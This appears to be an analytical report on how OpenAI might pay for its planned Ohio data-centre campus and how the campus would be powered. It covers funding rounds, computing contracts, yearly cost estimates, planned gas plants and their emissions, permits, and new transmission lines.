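Raising more money has become harder. In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and later cut that to $20 billion or less at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest. Some investors had already reduced their allocations by the end of October, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*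 (HedgeCo.Net, 2026). Still, investors have not abandoned OpenAI, since even the lower valuation is almost 50% higher than March's.

The $11 billion and the unconditional $87 billion add up to $98 billion, and any cash OpenAI had at the start of 2026 would increase that total. OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, so it can probably get through 2027 on money it has already raised, but the Ohio rent starts in 2028.

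The years after 2027 look more expensive. A presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal, possibly the Ohio lease, projected a total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Subtracting the $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. This is a rough figure because OpenAI may have changed its forecast for those years since July.

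The obvious way for OpenAI to raise so much is a share offering. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, also expected it to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December, OpenAI planned to do so in the first half of 2027, according to Faisal.

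Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its record offering in November. If OpenAI matched that and going public released Amazon's $35 billion, OpenAI would have about 70% of the $193 billion. But if its offering were delayed, OpenAI would also have to wait for Amazon's money, unless it reached the technological milestone first.

### OpenAI's other computing contracts

The Ohio rent is one of several very large bills that OpenAI has agreed to pay.

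| Supplier | What OpenAI gets | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6 gigawatts of data center capacity | about $320 billion | Most of it still in development | Signed |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud services | $250 billion | No dates disclosed | Committed, but timing unknown |
| Amazon | Cloud services, including 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips | $138 billion | Eight years | Signed |
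| SB Energy | The Ohio campus | about $391 billion (estimate) | 20 years, starting in 2028 | Signed, but due only as buildings open |
| SB Energy | The Milam County campus in Texas | about $37 billion (estimate) | 20 years (assumed) | Signed |
| Nvidia | About 12 gigawatts of computing | $450 billion to $600 billion | Through 2030 | Partly signed, partly planned |
| Broadcom | Roughly 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Not disclosed | First 1.3 gigawatts in Broadcom's 2027 fiscal year | Agreed, but needs sites |
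| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Not disclosed | Several years | Agreed, but needs sites |

Most of the terms for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Broadcom come from *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, an article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site. The Oracle amount is an estimate. According to 鲍's *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, S&P thinks OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue.

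The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and SB Energy add up to about $1.1 trillion. OpenAI doesn't owe that much now, because the payments stretch over decades and some depend on suppliers finishing buildings. The Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD rows can't simply be added to that total, because some of those chips will go into data centers listed elsewhere in the table. Nvidia's total is the least precise, because Nvidia describes it as OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" without separating the two.

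OpenAI's own totals have risen quickly:

- In February 2026, it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030.
- In July, the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.
- The July presentation put computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030.

The two higher totals both date from July, so they probably count different things. Stan points out that part of the rise since February may also come from a difference in definition. Even the lower July figure is 25% more than OpenAI had planned in February.

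OpenAI's projected cash burn fell, however, from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that partners are paying for much of the construction, so OpenAI's spending plans can grow while its cash burn shrinks. The Ohio campus works this way, with OpenAI paying for the buildings through rent, mostly after 2030. SB Energy expects only about $13 billion from all its contracts in the first four years of its forecast, so the Ohio rent can be at most about 1.5% of the $856 billion. A forecast that stops in 2030 therefore leaves out nearly all of the rent.

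### What the campus would cost each year

The estimates below use the average rent worked out earlier and Nvidia's range of $35 billion to $47 billion per IT-GW for chips. They spread the chips' cost evenly over five years and assume the chips are worth nothing after that. They also include electricity at a hypothetical $50 per megawatt-hour, though the rent may already include it. The first column assumes the initial 800 megawatts are computing load.

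| Yearly cost | 0.8 IT-GW | 4.25 IT-GW | 8 IT-GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1.9 billion | $10.3 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Electricity, if separate | $0.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Chips | $5.6 billion to $7.5 billion | $30 billion to $40 billion | $56 billion to $75 billion |
| Total | $8 billion to $10 billion | $42 billion to $52 billion | $79 billion to $98 billion |

Chips make up almost three-quarters of the total. OpenAI could manage the rent and still be unable to afford the campus, because the buildings generate no revenue without chips.

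The table leaves out interest, staff and power for cooling. If OpenAI financed the chips at 10% and repaid the loan in equal yearly payments over five years, interest would raise the cost of the chips by about a third, adding $18 billion to $24 billion a year for the full campus.

Spreading the cost of the chips over five years also hides the fact that someone has to pay for them when they arrive. The first set for the guaranteed buildings would cost $150 billion to $200 billion by about 2030, roughly as much as OpenAI's whole projected cash burn for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI will almost certainly have to rent most of these chips or borrow against them instead of buying them outright.

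### How much revenue it would need

The revenue OpenAI needs depends on what share of it can go to computing, and its plans imply a very high share. If revenue grows at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to the $350 billion that the July presentation projects for 2030, it would total about $880 billion from 2026 to 2030. The $856 billion for computing and infrastructure would take up nearly all of that.

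A company can do this only while someone else pays for its staff and everything else. If OpenAI had to cover its costs from its own revenue, it could spend at most about 75% of that revenue on computing. Spending 50% would leave room for research, sales and some profit.

| Revenue needed for the campus alone | 0.8 IT-GW | 4.25 IT-GW | 8 IT-GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| If computing takes 75% of revenue | $11 billion to $13 billion | $56 billion to $70 billion | $106 billion to $131 billion |
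| If computing takes 50% of revenue | $16 billion to $20 billion | $84 billion to $104 billion | $159 billion to $197 billion |

OpenAI's current revenue would support the first 800 megawatts at either share. The guaranteed 4.25 IT-GW would require more revenue than OpenAI earns now, but no more than it forecasts for 2027. The full campus would require at least the 2027 forecast, and up to almost twice that at the lower share.

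These amounts are too low, because they assume OpenAI has no other computing to pay for. If the whole Ohio campus ran on Nvidia hardware, OpenAI's plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would come to nearly 32 gigawatts, of which Ohio is about a quarter. If the rest cost as much per gigawatt as Ohio, OpenAI's total computing bill would be roughly $320 billion to $390 billion a year. The low end would take up nearly all of the $350 billion it projects for 2030, and the high end would exceed it.

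The rest may well be cheaper, since OpenAI is designing its own chips with Broadcom partly to save money, and some of it may be delayed or cancelled. But on these numbers, even if OpenAI met its own forecast for 2030, it could not comfortably pay for everything it has announced. It would need to keep growing quickly after 2030, pay much less for computing or build less.

### Why OpenAI might be able to pay

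OpenAI wrote in August that it would fund its Ohio commitments "through revenue and cash flow" from its growth and "capital raised from investors". Its cash flow is negative and it expects that to continue in 2027, so investors' money may well cover part of the rent when the first buildings open.

Growth is the main reason to think OpenAI can afford the lease. Brockman argues that OpenAI now supplies businesses as well as consumers, and businesses now account for most of its revenue. In March their share was a little over 40%, according to IT Brief UK. This shift should help OpenAI keep up with a 20-year lease if companies that build its models into their work are slower to leave than monthly ChatGPT subscribers.

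If OpenAI's annual revenue reached $350 billion in 2030 and stayed there, rent and electricity for the full campus would take less than 7% of it. Including chips, the campus would take 23% to 28%, about the same as the campus's share of OpenAI's planned computing.

Nvidia argues that computing brings in revenue. It wrote in its August post that AI labs are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support", and that a shortage of computing limits them more than a shortage of customers. OpenAI seems to agree. According to 鲍 and 张, a person familiar with OpenAI's figures told the New York Times in September that the company was still very short of computing. If that lasts, each building in Ohio would help pay for itself soon after opening. The argument was weaker by December, when OpenAI's sales had not grown for two months.

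The lease also gives OpenAI time, because the rent starts one building at a time. If OpenAI's finances got worse before 2030, lenders would probably refuse to finance the later buildings, and its rent would stop rising. OpenAI could end up with a smaller campus without having missed a payment. This protects OpenAI much less once a building opens, because it then owes rent on that building for 20 years.

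Friar told staff in August that the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility over when to list its shares. At its $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI could also raise a year's rent for the whole campus by selling about 1.6% of the company. This works only while investors accept that valuation, and they were already hesitating in December over $20 billion.

OpenAI might also sublet space it didn't need, if the leases allow it. According to 鲍 and 张, Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. OpenAI should easily find subtenants in that market. But by early December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips.

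### Why it might not

On July 12, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and named OpenAI as a key credit risk, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. S&P was concerned that if OpenAI failed, Oracle would be left with data centers it could not fill. The other main reason for the cut was Oracle's own spending. But SB Energy depends on OpenAI far more than Oracle does, and has no profitable software business to fall back on.

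Lenders have been cautious too. SoftBank had to cut a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found OpenAI hard to value, according to 董.

OpenAI also faces a rival with more revenue and much smaller losses. Anthropic reported almost $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The revenue gap is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI excludes its partners' cut of some sales. OpenAI grew slightly faster than Anthropic that quarter, but partly through aggressive price cuts, according to Bloomberg. Low prices make it harder to cover fixed costs such as rent.

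One investor who owns shares in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Two other investors thought that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improved quickly.

The most serious problem is that OpenAI's sources of money are likely to fail together. If sales disappoint, investors will probably value the company less highly just when it needs more money from them. If revenue reached $105 billion in 2027 and then stopped growing, the full campus would take 75% to 94% of it, before OpenAI paid Oracle, Microsoft or Amazon anything. If revenue settled at $175 billion, half the 2030 projection, the campus would still take 45% to 56%.

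OpenAI would probably cut its spending on chips first, by keeping old ones longer or leaving some buildings partly empty. That could keep it out of default for years, because rent and electricity for the full campus come to only about $23 billion. But a partly empty campus would bring in less revenue, and the rent would stay the same.

The rent on the first few buildings therefore looks safe unless OpenAI collapses. The guaranteed 4.25 IT-GW looks affordable if OpenAI gets reasonably close to its forecasts. OpenAI's commitment to the full campus makes sense only if it roughly meets those forecasts and other companies keep financing much of its computing.

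### What a credit rating would show

OpenAI had no rating from the major agencies in early December, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina. Rao reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) that the two companies' bankers were pushing for both to get investment-grade ratings quickly. They were aiming for BBB-, Oracle's grade, according to 鲍. That rating would let OpenAI sell bonds to insurers and banks.

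OpenAI is unlikely to get that grade soon. Investment managers expected Anthropic's debt to be rated BB, below investment grade, even after its record share offering, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). In October AIR Platforms, a start-up that uses AI to rate companies, rated Anthropic investment grade and OpenAI below it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). Lenders give little weight to a start-up's rating, but both assessments suggest that OpenAI would fall short of BBB-.

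The Ohio lease could make it harder for OpenAI to get a good rating. Oracle had $260 billion of data center lease obligations that did not appear on its balance sheet, and these were among the reasons given for its downgrade. OpenAI's estimated rent in Ohio is one and a half times that amount, and OpenAI doesn't have Oracle's profits.

If OpenAI reached the rating that ends Nvidia's guarantees, that would still be good evidence that it could pay its bills for the next few years. A rating agency would have examined accounts and contracts that few outsiders can see. But the agency could change the rating long before the 20-year lease ends, and bond investors don't always agree with ratings. In the summer of 2026, for instance, SpaceX's bonds traded as though they were riskier than their rating implied. Nvidia also redacted the rating it requires, which could be higher than BBB-. Lenders in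 Ohio would learn more from the interest rate that investors charged OpenAI on a long-term bond with no guarantor.

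## Generating 10 gigawatts of power

The existing grid can supply most of the first 800 megawatts at PORTS-Pike in 2028. Almost all the electricity after that has to come from new gas plants, which Japan has promised to finance and the US government would control. In mid-November 2026, Ohio regulators were still considering the first plant. That plant and the 800 megawatts from the grid could power about four of the nine buildings that Nvidia has agreed to guarantee.

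### From the existing grid to new plants

The Energy Department and a local redevelopment group have marketed the site as having up to 4,860 megawatts of delivery capacity, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. That is six times what OpenAI expects to use in 2028. But power lines only deliver electricity generated elsewhere, and the region has little to spare. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, expects about 30 gigawatts of new data center demand by 2030.

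The new plants will be "connected to the grid", as OpenAI put it in August, so the campus can keep running when one of them breaks down.

Other Ohio developers are avoiding the grid. On November 19, the Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves large power plants in the state, allowed developers in two counties to build gas plants that will each serve a neighboring data center without connecting to the grid, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). One of the plants will have 1,350 megawatts of gas generation and 1,040 megawatts of batteries. Such a plant doesn't have to wait for PJM to study its effect on the grid, but it needs its own backup.

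### What the federal documents confirm

The Energy Department published a press release and a fact sheet about the campus on March 20. The Commerce Department also posted the fact sheet, under the title *The Trump Administration is Bringing New Power Online, Lowering Energy Prices*. The documents confirm the main figures but leave out who will own the gas plants and what will generate the rest of the power.

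| Point | Energy Department documents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total new generation | 10 GW | The August press release gives at least 10 GW |
| Gas | 9.2 GW in one document, "at least" 9.2 GW in the other | About 10.2 GW by October |
| Other generation | Not specified | Possibly none |
| Funding for the gas plants | $33.3 billion from Japan | Japanese lenders had announced $1.9 billion by May |
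| Builder | SB Energy | SB Energy's prospectus names a SoftBank affiliate instead |
| Owner | Not specified | A company controlled by the US government |

*PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026) gives the 10.2-gigawatt figure and puts the campus's demand at roughly 10 gigawatts. If 10.2 gigawatts is right, gas could supply the whole campus, and the developers may have dropped whatever they had planned for the other 0.8 gigawatts.

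There may never have been a plan to generate the missing 0.8 gigawatts. That amount equals the first 800 megawatts, which will come largely through the existing grid, so someone may have added the two stages together. That would conflict with the Department of Energy fact sheet, which describes all 10 gigawatts as new generation.

Abhijeet Sathe of SB Energy promised in August to "generate an electron for an electron", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association. SB Energy might manage that over a whole year, but not in every hour. If breakdowns and maintenance kept 10% of gas capacity offline on average, 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants could supply about 9.2 gigawatts. That would be enough for a campus that used 9 gigawatts on average, but when the campus needed all 10, the grid would have to supply the difference.

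Bloomberg's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US's Largest* (2026) compares the gas project's capacity to that of about nine traditional nuclear reactors, enough for 7.4 million homes. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, its notice to the federal permitting council, refers to several gas plants rather than one, and the first would have a capacity of about 1.7 gigawatts.

### Japan's money and federal ownership

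Japan expects to get its $33.3 billion back. According to Power Magazine, under Japan's agreement with the United States, a committee led by the commerce secretary recommends projects and the president chooses among them. The United States then sets up and controls a company for each project. Japan has at least 45 business days to decide whether to provide the money, mostly through loans and loan guarantees. If Japan refuses, the United States can raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

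The two governments share each project's cash flow equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, including interest. After that, the United States gets 90%.

These terms are the best evidence that the federal government would control the Ohio plants. They fit SB Energy's prospectus, which describes a company owned jointly by the Commerce Department and an arm of a Japanese state bank. They also fit a similar deal for gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* reported in March that NextEra, an American energy company, would build those plants for $33 billion under joint Japanese and American ownership.

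The federal government would therefore lease out the campus's federal land, own part of its power plants and issue some of the permits it needs. That should help the project get attention from federal agencies, but it also gives the government a financial interest in approving the project. Federal officials were still promoting the investment in October, when Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, visited Cincinnati (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

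Most of the money had not arrived by spring. On April 17, the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) agreed to lend about $630 million toward the project. Private banks brought the total to $1.885 billion, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). This sum, which JBIC calls the initial investment, is about 6% of the $33.3 billion. At the project's average cost, it would pay for less than a third of the first plant.

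### Why the plants look expensive

The budget of $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts comes to about $3,600 per kilowatt, more than twice the cost of another new gas plant in Ohio. In August, the siting board approved Chestnut Run, a 1,300-megawatt plant in Carroll County that will cost $2 billion, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio OKs First Non-Data-Center Gas Plant Since 2019 in Carroll Co* (2026). At that rate, about $1,540 per kilowatt, 9.2 gigawatts would cost about $14 billion, or $21 billion if Chestnut Run ended up costing 50% more than planned.

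Some of the $33.3 billion may be for more than the plants, since JBIC describes the project as gas plants and "related transmission infrastructure". If the budget includes all $4.2 billion of the planned grid works, the plants still cost about $3,200 per kilowatt. The new pipeline, interest during construction, a reserve for overruns and extra payments for early delivery of turbines could explain more of the gap. If the developers now plan 10.2 gigawatts for the same money, the cost falls to about $3,300 per kilowatt before subtracting any grid works.

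The high cost matters less to OpenAI than it might seem. If the plants' owners recover $33.3 billion over 30 years at 7% interest, and the plants average 85% of full output, they would need about $39 per megawatt-hour to repay the construction cost, compared with $17 at Chestnut Run's rate. Fuel for an efficient plant would add about $26 per megawatt-hour with gas at $4 per million British thermal units (Btu).

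The total of $65 is well above the $50 assumed earlier for OpenAI's electricity. Using $65 instead would add about $1.1 billion a year to the full campus's estimated cost of $79 billion to $98 billion, an increase of a little over 1%. OpenAI and SB Energy therefore have good reason to pay more for plants that open sooner.

### Gas use and emissions

Efficient gas plants are usually combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use the hot exhaust to make steam for another. They need about 6.5 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour. At full output, 9.2 gigawatts of these plants would burn about 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 1.5% of US gas use. At 85% of full output, they would generate about 68.5 million megawatt-hours a year and emit about 26 million US tons of carbon dioxide.

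The first plant looks less efficient. It could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). Even if the plant ran at its full 1.7 gigawatts all year, those emissions would come to about 0.60 tons per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.38 for an efficient plant.

The developers may be planning simple-cycle turbines, which waste the heat in their exhaust but are quicker to install. The estimate might also include backup generators and other equipment at the site, or assume worse conditions than the plant would normally face. The table shows how much difference efficiency would make if all the plants were alike.

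| 9.2 GW of gas plants | Efficient plants | Plants with the first one's emission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gas use per day at full output | 1.4 billion cubic feet | about 2.2 billion cubic feet |
| Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour | 0.38 tons | 0.60 tons |
| Carbon dioxide per year at 85% output | 26 million tons | 41 million tons |

Oil & Gas Watch compares the first plant's emissions to those of 1.9 million cars and trucks. On the same basis, the full set of plants would emit as much as about 5.5 million vehicles if the plants were efficient and 8.7 million if they weren't. Neither estimate includes leaks from wells and pipelines of methane, a stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide.

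The first plant could also release nearly 2,400 tons a year of the pollutants that form smog and soot. If the others polluted at the same rate, the total would be about 13,000 tons a year. More efficient plants with good pollution controls should emit less, but the emissions from several plants close together would still add up.

About 54% of the people living within three miles have low incomes, and Pike County has the ninth-highest cancer rate of Ohio's 88 counties. The cancer rate helps explain why people who have lived near a uranium plant for decades might worry about another source of pollution, though it doesn't show how much harm a gas plant would do.

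### Permits and construction so far

The governments committed money before the developers had settled where to put the plants. JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026) says the bank had to decide on the loan before the documents for its environmental review were available. A questionnaire attached to the report, apparently from February, states that "the exact location of the gas turbines is not finalized yet". The developers had not yet prepared any environmental permit applications.

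Ohio Environmental Protection Agency records from September and October describe a gas plant of up to 1.77 gigawatts, according to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026). The state has also approved a permit for managing stormwater during construction. But Salley found no proof that every proposed facility had final approval or that full-scale construction was under way.

The first plant's air permit could take much of 2027. Federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution, and developers usually can't start building the turbines without a permit. The siting board may be quicker. It approved Chestnut Run in August, about four months after Marcellus Drilling News first reported on it.

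PJM also has to study how the plants and the campus would affect the grid. It hadn't heard of the project before the Trump administration announced it in February. On Energy Central, a power industry website, a writer who had worked closely with PJM for nine years called the plan "frankly, unrealistic". The writer objected that the developers wanted to add roughly 10 gigawatts each of generation and demand without completed grid studies.

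That criticism is weaker now that PJM has filed a plan to study the project, but PJM still has to do the study. PJM told Power Magazine that new plants normally spend one to two years in its study process, so a study that began in late 2026 could end as late as 2028, when the first buildings are due to open.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) gave 2026 as the expected start of construction. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March, but SB Energy's September prospectus, as quoted by Haaland, still listed the campus as "under development" and the company's first two Texas data centers as "under construction".

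### Turbines, pipelines and workers

SoftBank has spent heavily on generating equipment but has also changed its plans. By the end of September, it had paid ¥1.5 trillion ($9.48 billion) toward equipment for several American data center projects, including PORTS-Pike, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). That is about five times the first Japanese loans for the Ohio plants.

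In November, SoftBank recorded a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) on these arrangements because its requirements had changed. Most of the loss came from advance payments it couldn't get back.

The payments are a good sign for Ohio because large gas turbines are scarce, and a buyer without a reservation can wait years for one. The loss, though, suggests that SoftBank gave up some of the equipment or manufacturing capacity it had reserved. SoftBank could receive rebates of up to $2.1 billion on future purchases, so it probably still plans to buy from at least one of the same suppliers. But without delivery dates, it's hard to tell whether the Ohio turbines will arrive on time.

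The trade deal might help SoftBank find more equipment. GE Vernova, a major turbine maker, is on a list of companies that could supply projects under the deal, and JBIC says some Japanese companies are interested in supplying the Ohio project. These are possible sales, not orders. The Energy Department's fact sheet says the project has secured "long-lead items" and mentions high-voltage electrical equipment, but not turbines.

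The plants also need a new gas pipeline. Salley found a proposal for a 33-mile pipeline, and the Energy Department expects an interstate pipeline, which would normally need federal approval. At full output, 9.2 gigawatts of efficient plants would use about as much gas as a large interstate pipeline can carry. The first plant would use only 0.3 billion to 0.4 billion cubic feet a day, so a pipeline sized for that plant alone would be far too small to supply the rest.

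Gas plants, data centers, power lines and pipelines need many of the same electricians, welders and pipefitters. In March, the Energy Department expected more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years. By August, OpenAI and SB Energy were forecasting 35,000, more than the population of Pike County. Those workers may not all be there at once, but most will have to come from elsewhere. SB Energy has an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions, which may help it recruit them.

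### Will the power be ready in time?

The existing grid should have enough power for the first of the nine buildings covered by Nvidia's guarantee, but may not have enough for the second. The table uses the developers' ratio of 10 gigawatts of generation for every 8 gigawatts of computing, and assumes that the existing grid supplies 0.8 gigawatts in total.

| Buildings open | Computing load | Generation needed | New generation needed |
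|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 GW | 0.6 GW | None |
| 2 | 0.9 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 4 | 1.9 GW | 2.4 GW | 1.6 GW |
| 5 | 2.4 GW | 3.0 GW | 2.2 GW |
| 9 | 4.25 GW | 5.3 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 17 | 8 GW | 10 GW | 9.2 GW |

The first gas plant's 1.7 gigawatts would therefore be enough for the fourth building but not the fifth. If the 800 megawatts in 2028 are computing load rather than total power, the grid would supply about 1 gigawatt, but the fifth building would still need a second gas plant.

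The first plant could plausibly open in 2029. If it gets its permits by mid-2027, simple-cycle turbines might take about two years to install. A combined-cycle plant would probably take about three, which would delay the opening until 2030.

Nvidia expects all nine buildings to be finished in 2030. To power them, the developers need another 2.8 gigawatts of generation by then, or about two plants the size of Chestnut Run. They would have to get permits, turbines and gas for those plants while still building the first one. The last eight buildings need another 4.7 gigawatts by 2032. The full schedule therefore looks unlikely, although the first few buildings could open roughly on time.

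SB Energy could ask to draw more power from the grid until its plants are ready. The site's advertised delivery capacity of 4,860 megawatts is almost enough for all nine guaranteed buildings, but PJM would need enough generation elsewhere to supply the site. According to the Energy Department's fact sheet, the project will temporarily cut its power use, or supply backup power to the grid, during emergencies. That would make it easier for PJM to accept a larger connection, but OpenAI would have to accept interruptions or run on backup generators.

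SB Energy and its lenders would suffer first if the power came late, because OpenAI presumably wouldn't owe rent on a building without electricity. If five finished buildings had no power for a year, SB Energy would go without about $5.8 billion in rent.

### Gas and the alternatives

Gas plants suit a campus that runs day and night because they can generate power at any hour as long as they have fuel. They are also quicker to build than conventional nuclear reactors, and eastern Ohio has large gas fields. If OpenAI failed, the plants' owners could sell the power to other customers on PJM's grid, so the plants would be easier to reuse than the data centers.

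Gas plants are not always reliable. They made up most of the capacity that failed unexpectedly in PJM's region during a severe winter storm in December 2022. Several large plants in one county could all stop if they depended on the same pipeline and it failed. Fuel prices are another risk. Every $1 increase in the gas price per million Btu would add about $450 million a year to the cost of running 9.2 gigawatts of efficient plants.

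The project's size also worries analysts, who saw more potential pitfalls than promise in it, according to *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026). Chestnut Run was the first gas plant Ohio had approved since 2019 that wasn't meant for a data center, and PORTS-Pike needs the equivalent of seven Chestnut Runs. Building in stages reduces this risk, because the developers could stop after two or three plants if OpenAI needed less power.

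Oklo, a company developing advanced reactors, plans a 1.2-gigawatt nuclear campus in Pike County to support Meta's data centers, according to Power Magazine. Centrus, a nuclear fuel company, already enriches uranium at the Piketon site. Neither project would help power OpenAI's buildings by 2032.

Solar farms near the campus couldn't replace the gas plants, although SB Energy has more experience with solar than with gas. Panels in Ohio produce about 20% of their maximum output on average, so supplying an average of 9 gigawatts would take about 45 gigawatts of panels. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 420 square miles, nearly all of Pike County. The campus would also need enormous batteries for nights and cloudy weeks. If the missing 0.8 gigawatts is solar, it would supply only about 2% of the power the computers use.

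Solar farms elsewhere on PJM's grid could still reduce how much gas the plants burn. If 10 gigawatts of panels replaced power from efficient gas plants, they would avoid about 7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly a quarter of the lower estimate of the Ohio project's emissions. SB Energy would still need the gas plants at night, so the solar farms would add to the cost of powering the campus.

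## Transmission lines and other customers' electricity bills

SB Energy has promised to pay for at least $4.2 billion of new power lines and substations for PORTS-Pike. If the campus opens as planned and SB Energy pays as promised, other customers should be fairly safe from their cost. But the promise doesn't cover the campus's effect on the prices of electricity, gas and generating capacity. It is also unclear who would pay for the lines if the campus failed.

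### Who controls the connection

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Connects the campus and builds the new lines |
| PJM | Runs the regional grid and its electricity markets, and plans new transmission |
| Ohio Power Siting Board | Approves or rejects large power lines and their routes |
| Public Utilities Commission of Ohio | Regulates what AEP Ohio charges customers in the state |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Regulates PJM's rules and interstate transmission charges |

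PJM's grid serves 67 million people, according to PJM (2026). If PJM spreads a cost across its region, customers far from Ohio help pay it.

PJM and AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, use different figures for the campus's electricity demand. PJM's filing with FERC puts it at about 9.57 gigawatts, according to *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line* (Salley, 2026). That would leave about 19% on top of the computing load for cooling and losses. AEP counts the campus as 10.4 gigawatts of contracted demand, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). AEP's figure may include room for growth or a safety margin, and it is slightly more than the planned gas plants could produce with every plant running.

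### Why the campus needs new lines

At least some of the gas plants would be about 50 miles from the campus. According to Salley, PJM's filing puts gas-fired generation at the far end of a planned line from Piketon to the Gavin substation in Gallia County. That line would carry the plants' power to the campus.

Even a campus with all its power plants next door would need large lines so that the grid could back the plants up. AEP Transmission's *Piketon Area Improvements Project* explains that the campus also needs several power sources so that the grid can keep operating if one line fails. If three new lines shared 9,570 megawatts equally, each would carry about 3,190 megawatts. If one failed, the other two would each have to carry about 4,785.

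AEP Ohio plans to use 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage on the American grid. Each can carry six times as much energy as a 345-kilovolt line, according to AEP Ohio (2026).

### The three lines

The new lines would meet at a new substation called Baku, near Piketon. The Energy Department's fact sheet lists four new substations in all. AEP Ohio would build the lines and presumably own them, as it owns its existing network.

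The Baku–Gavin line is the furthest along. It would run about 50 miles through Pike, Jackson and Gallia counties and cost about $1.1 billion, including the Baku substation, according to the Ohio Farm Bureau. The line would need a strip of land 200 feet wide, or about 1,200 acres in total. AEP has applied to the siting board, which scheduled a public hearing for October 27. Three environmental groups oppose the project.

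The Hanging Rock–Baku line would run north from Lawrence County, with about 33 miles of new line and 7 miles of rebuilt line. AEP held public meetings about it in September but didn't yet have a siting case number. The Baku–Adkins line would run north through Ross County to Pickaway County. The Farm Bureau describes the first two lines but not this one, so Baku–Adkins is probably at an earlier stage.

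If Hanging Rock–Baku costs as much per mile as Baku–Gavin, the two lines together would cost about $2 billion. That would leave $2.2 billion for Baku–Adkins, the other substations and any smaller upgrades.

In March, AEP Ohio expected power to start reaching the site in 2029. It probably meant power from the new lines, since the 800 megawatts due in 2028 will mostly use existing ones. To meet the 2029 date, AEP Ohio would have to get a route approved, acquire the land and build at least one 765-kilovolt line in about three years.

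### Who pays for the lines

By default, other customers would pay for part of the PORTS-Pike transmission lines, because utilities recover the cost of such lines from all their customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 37 transmission projects in Ohio, costing $1.3 billion, that PJM included in its 2024 plan because of data centers. The PORTS-Pike lines would cost more than three times as much as those 37 projects combined.

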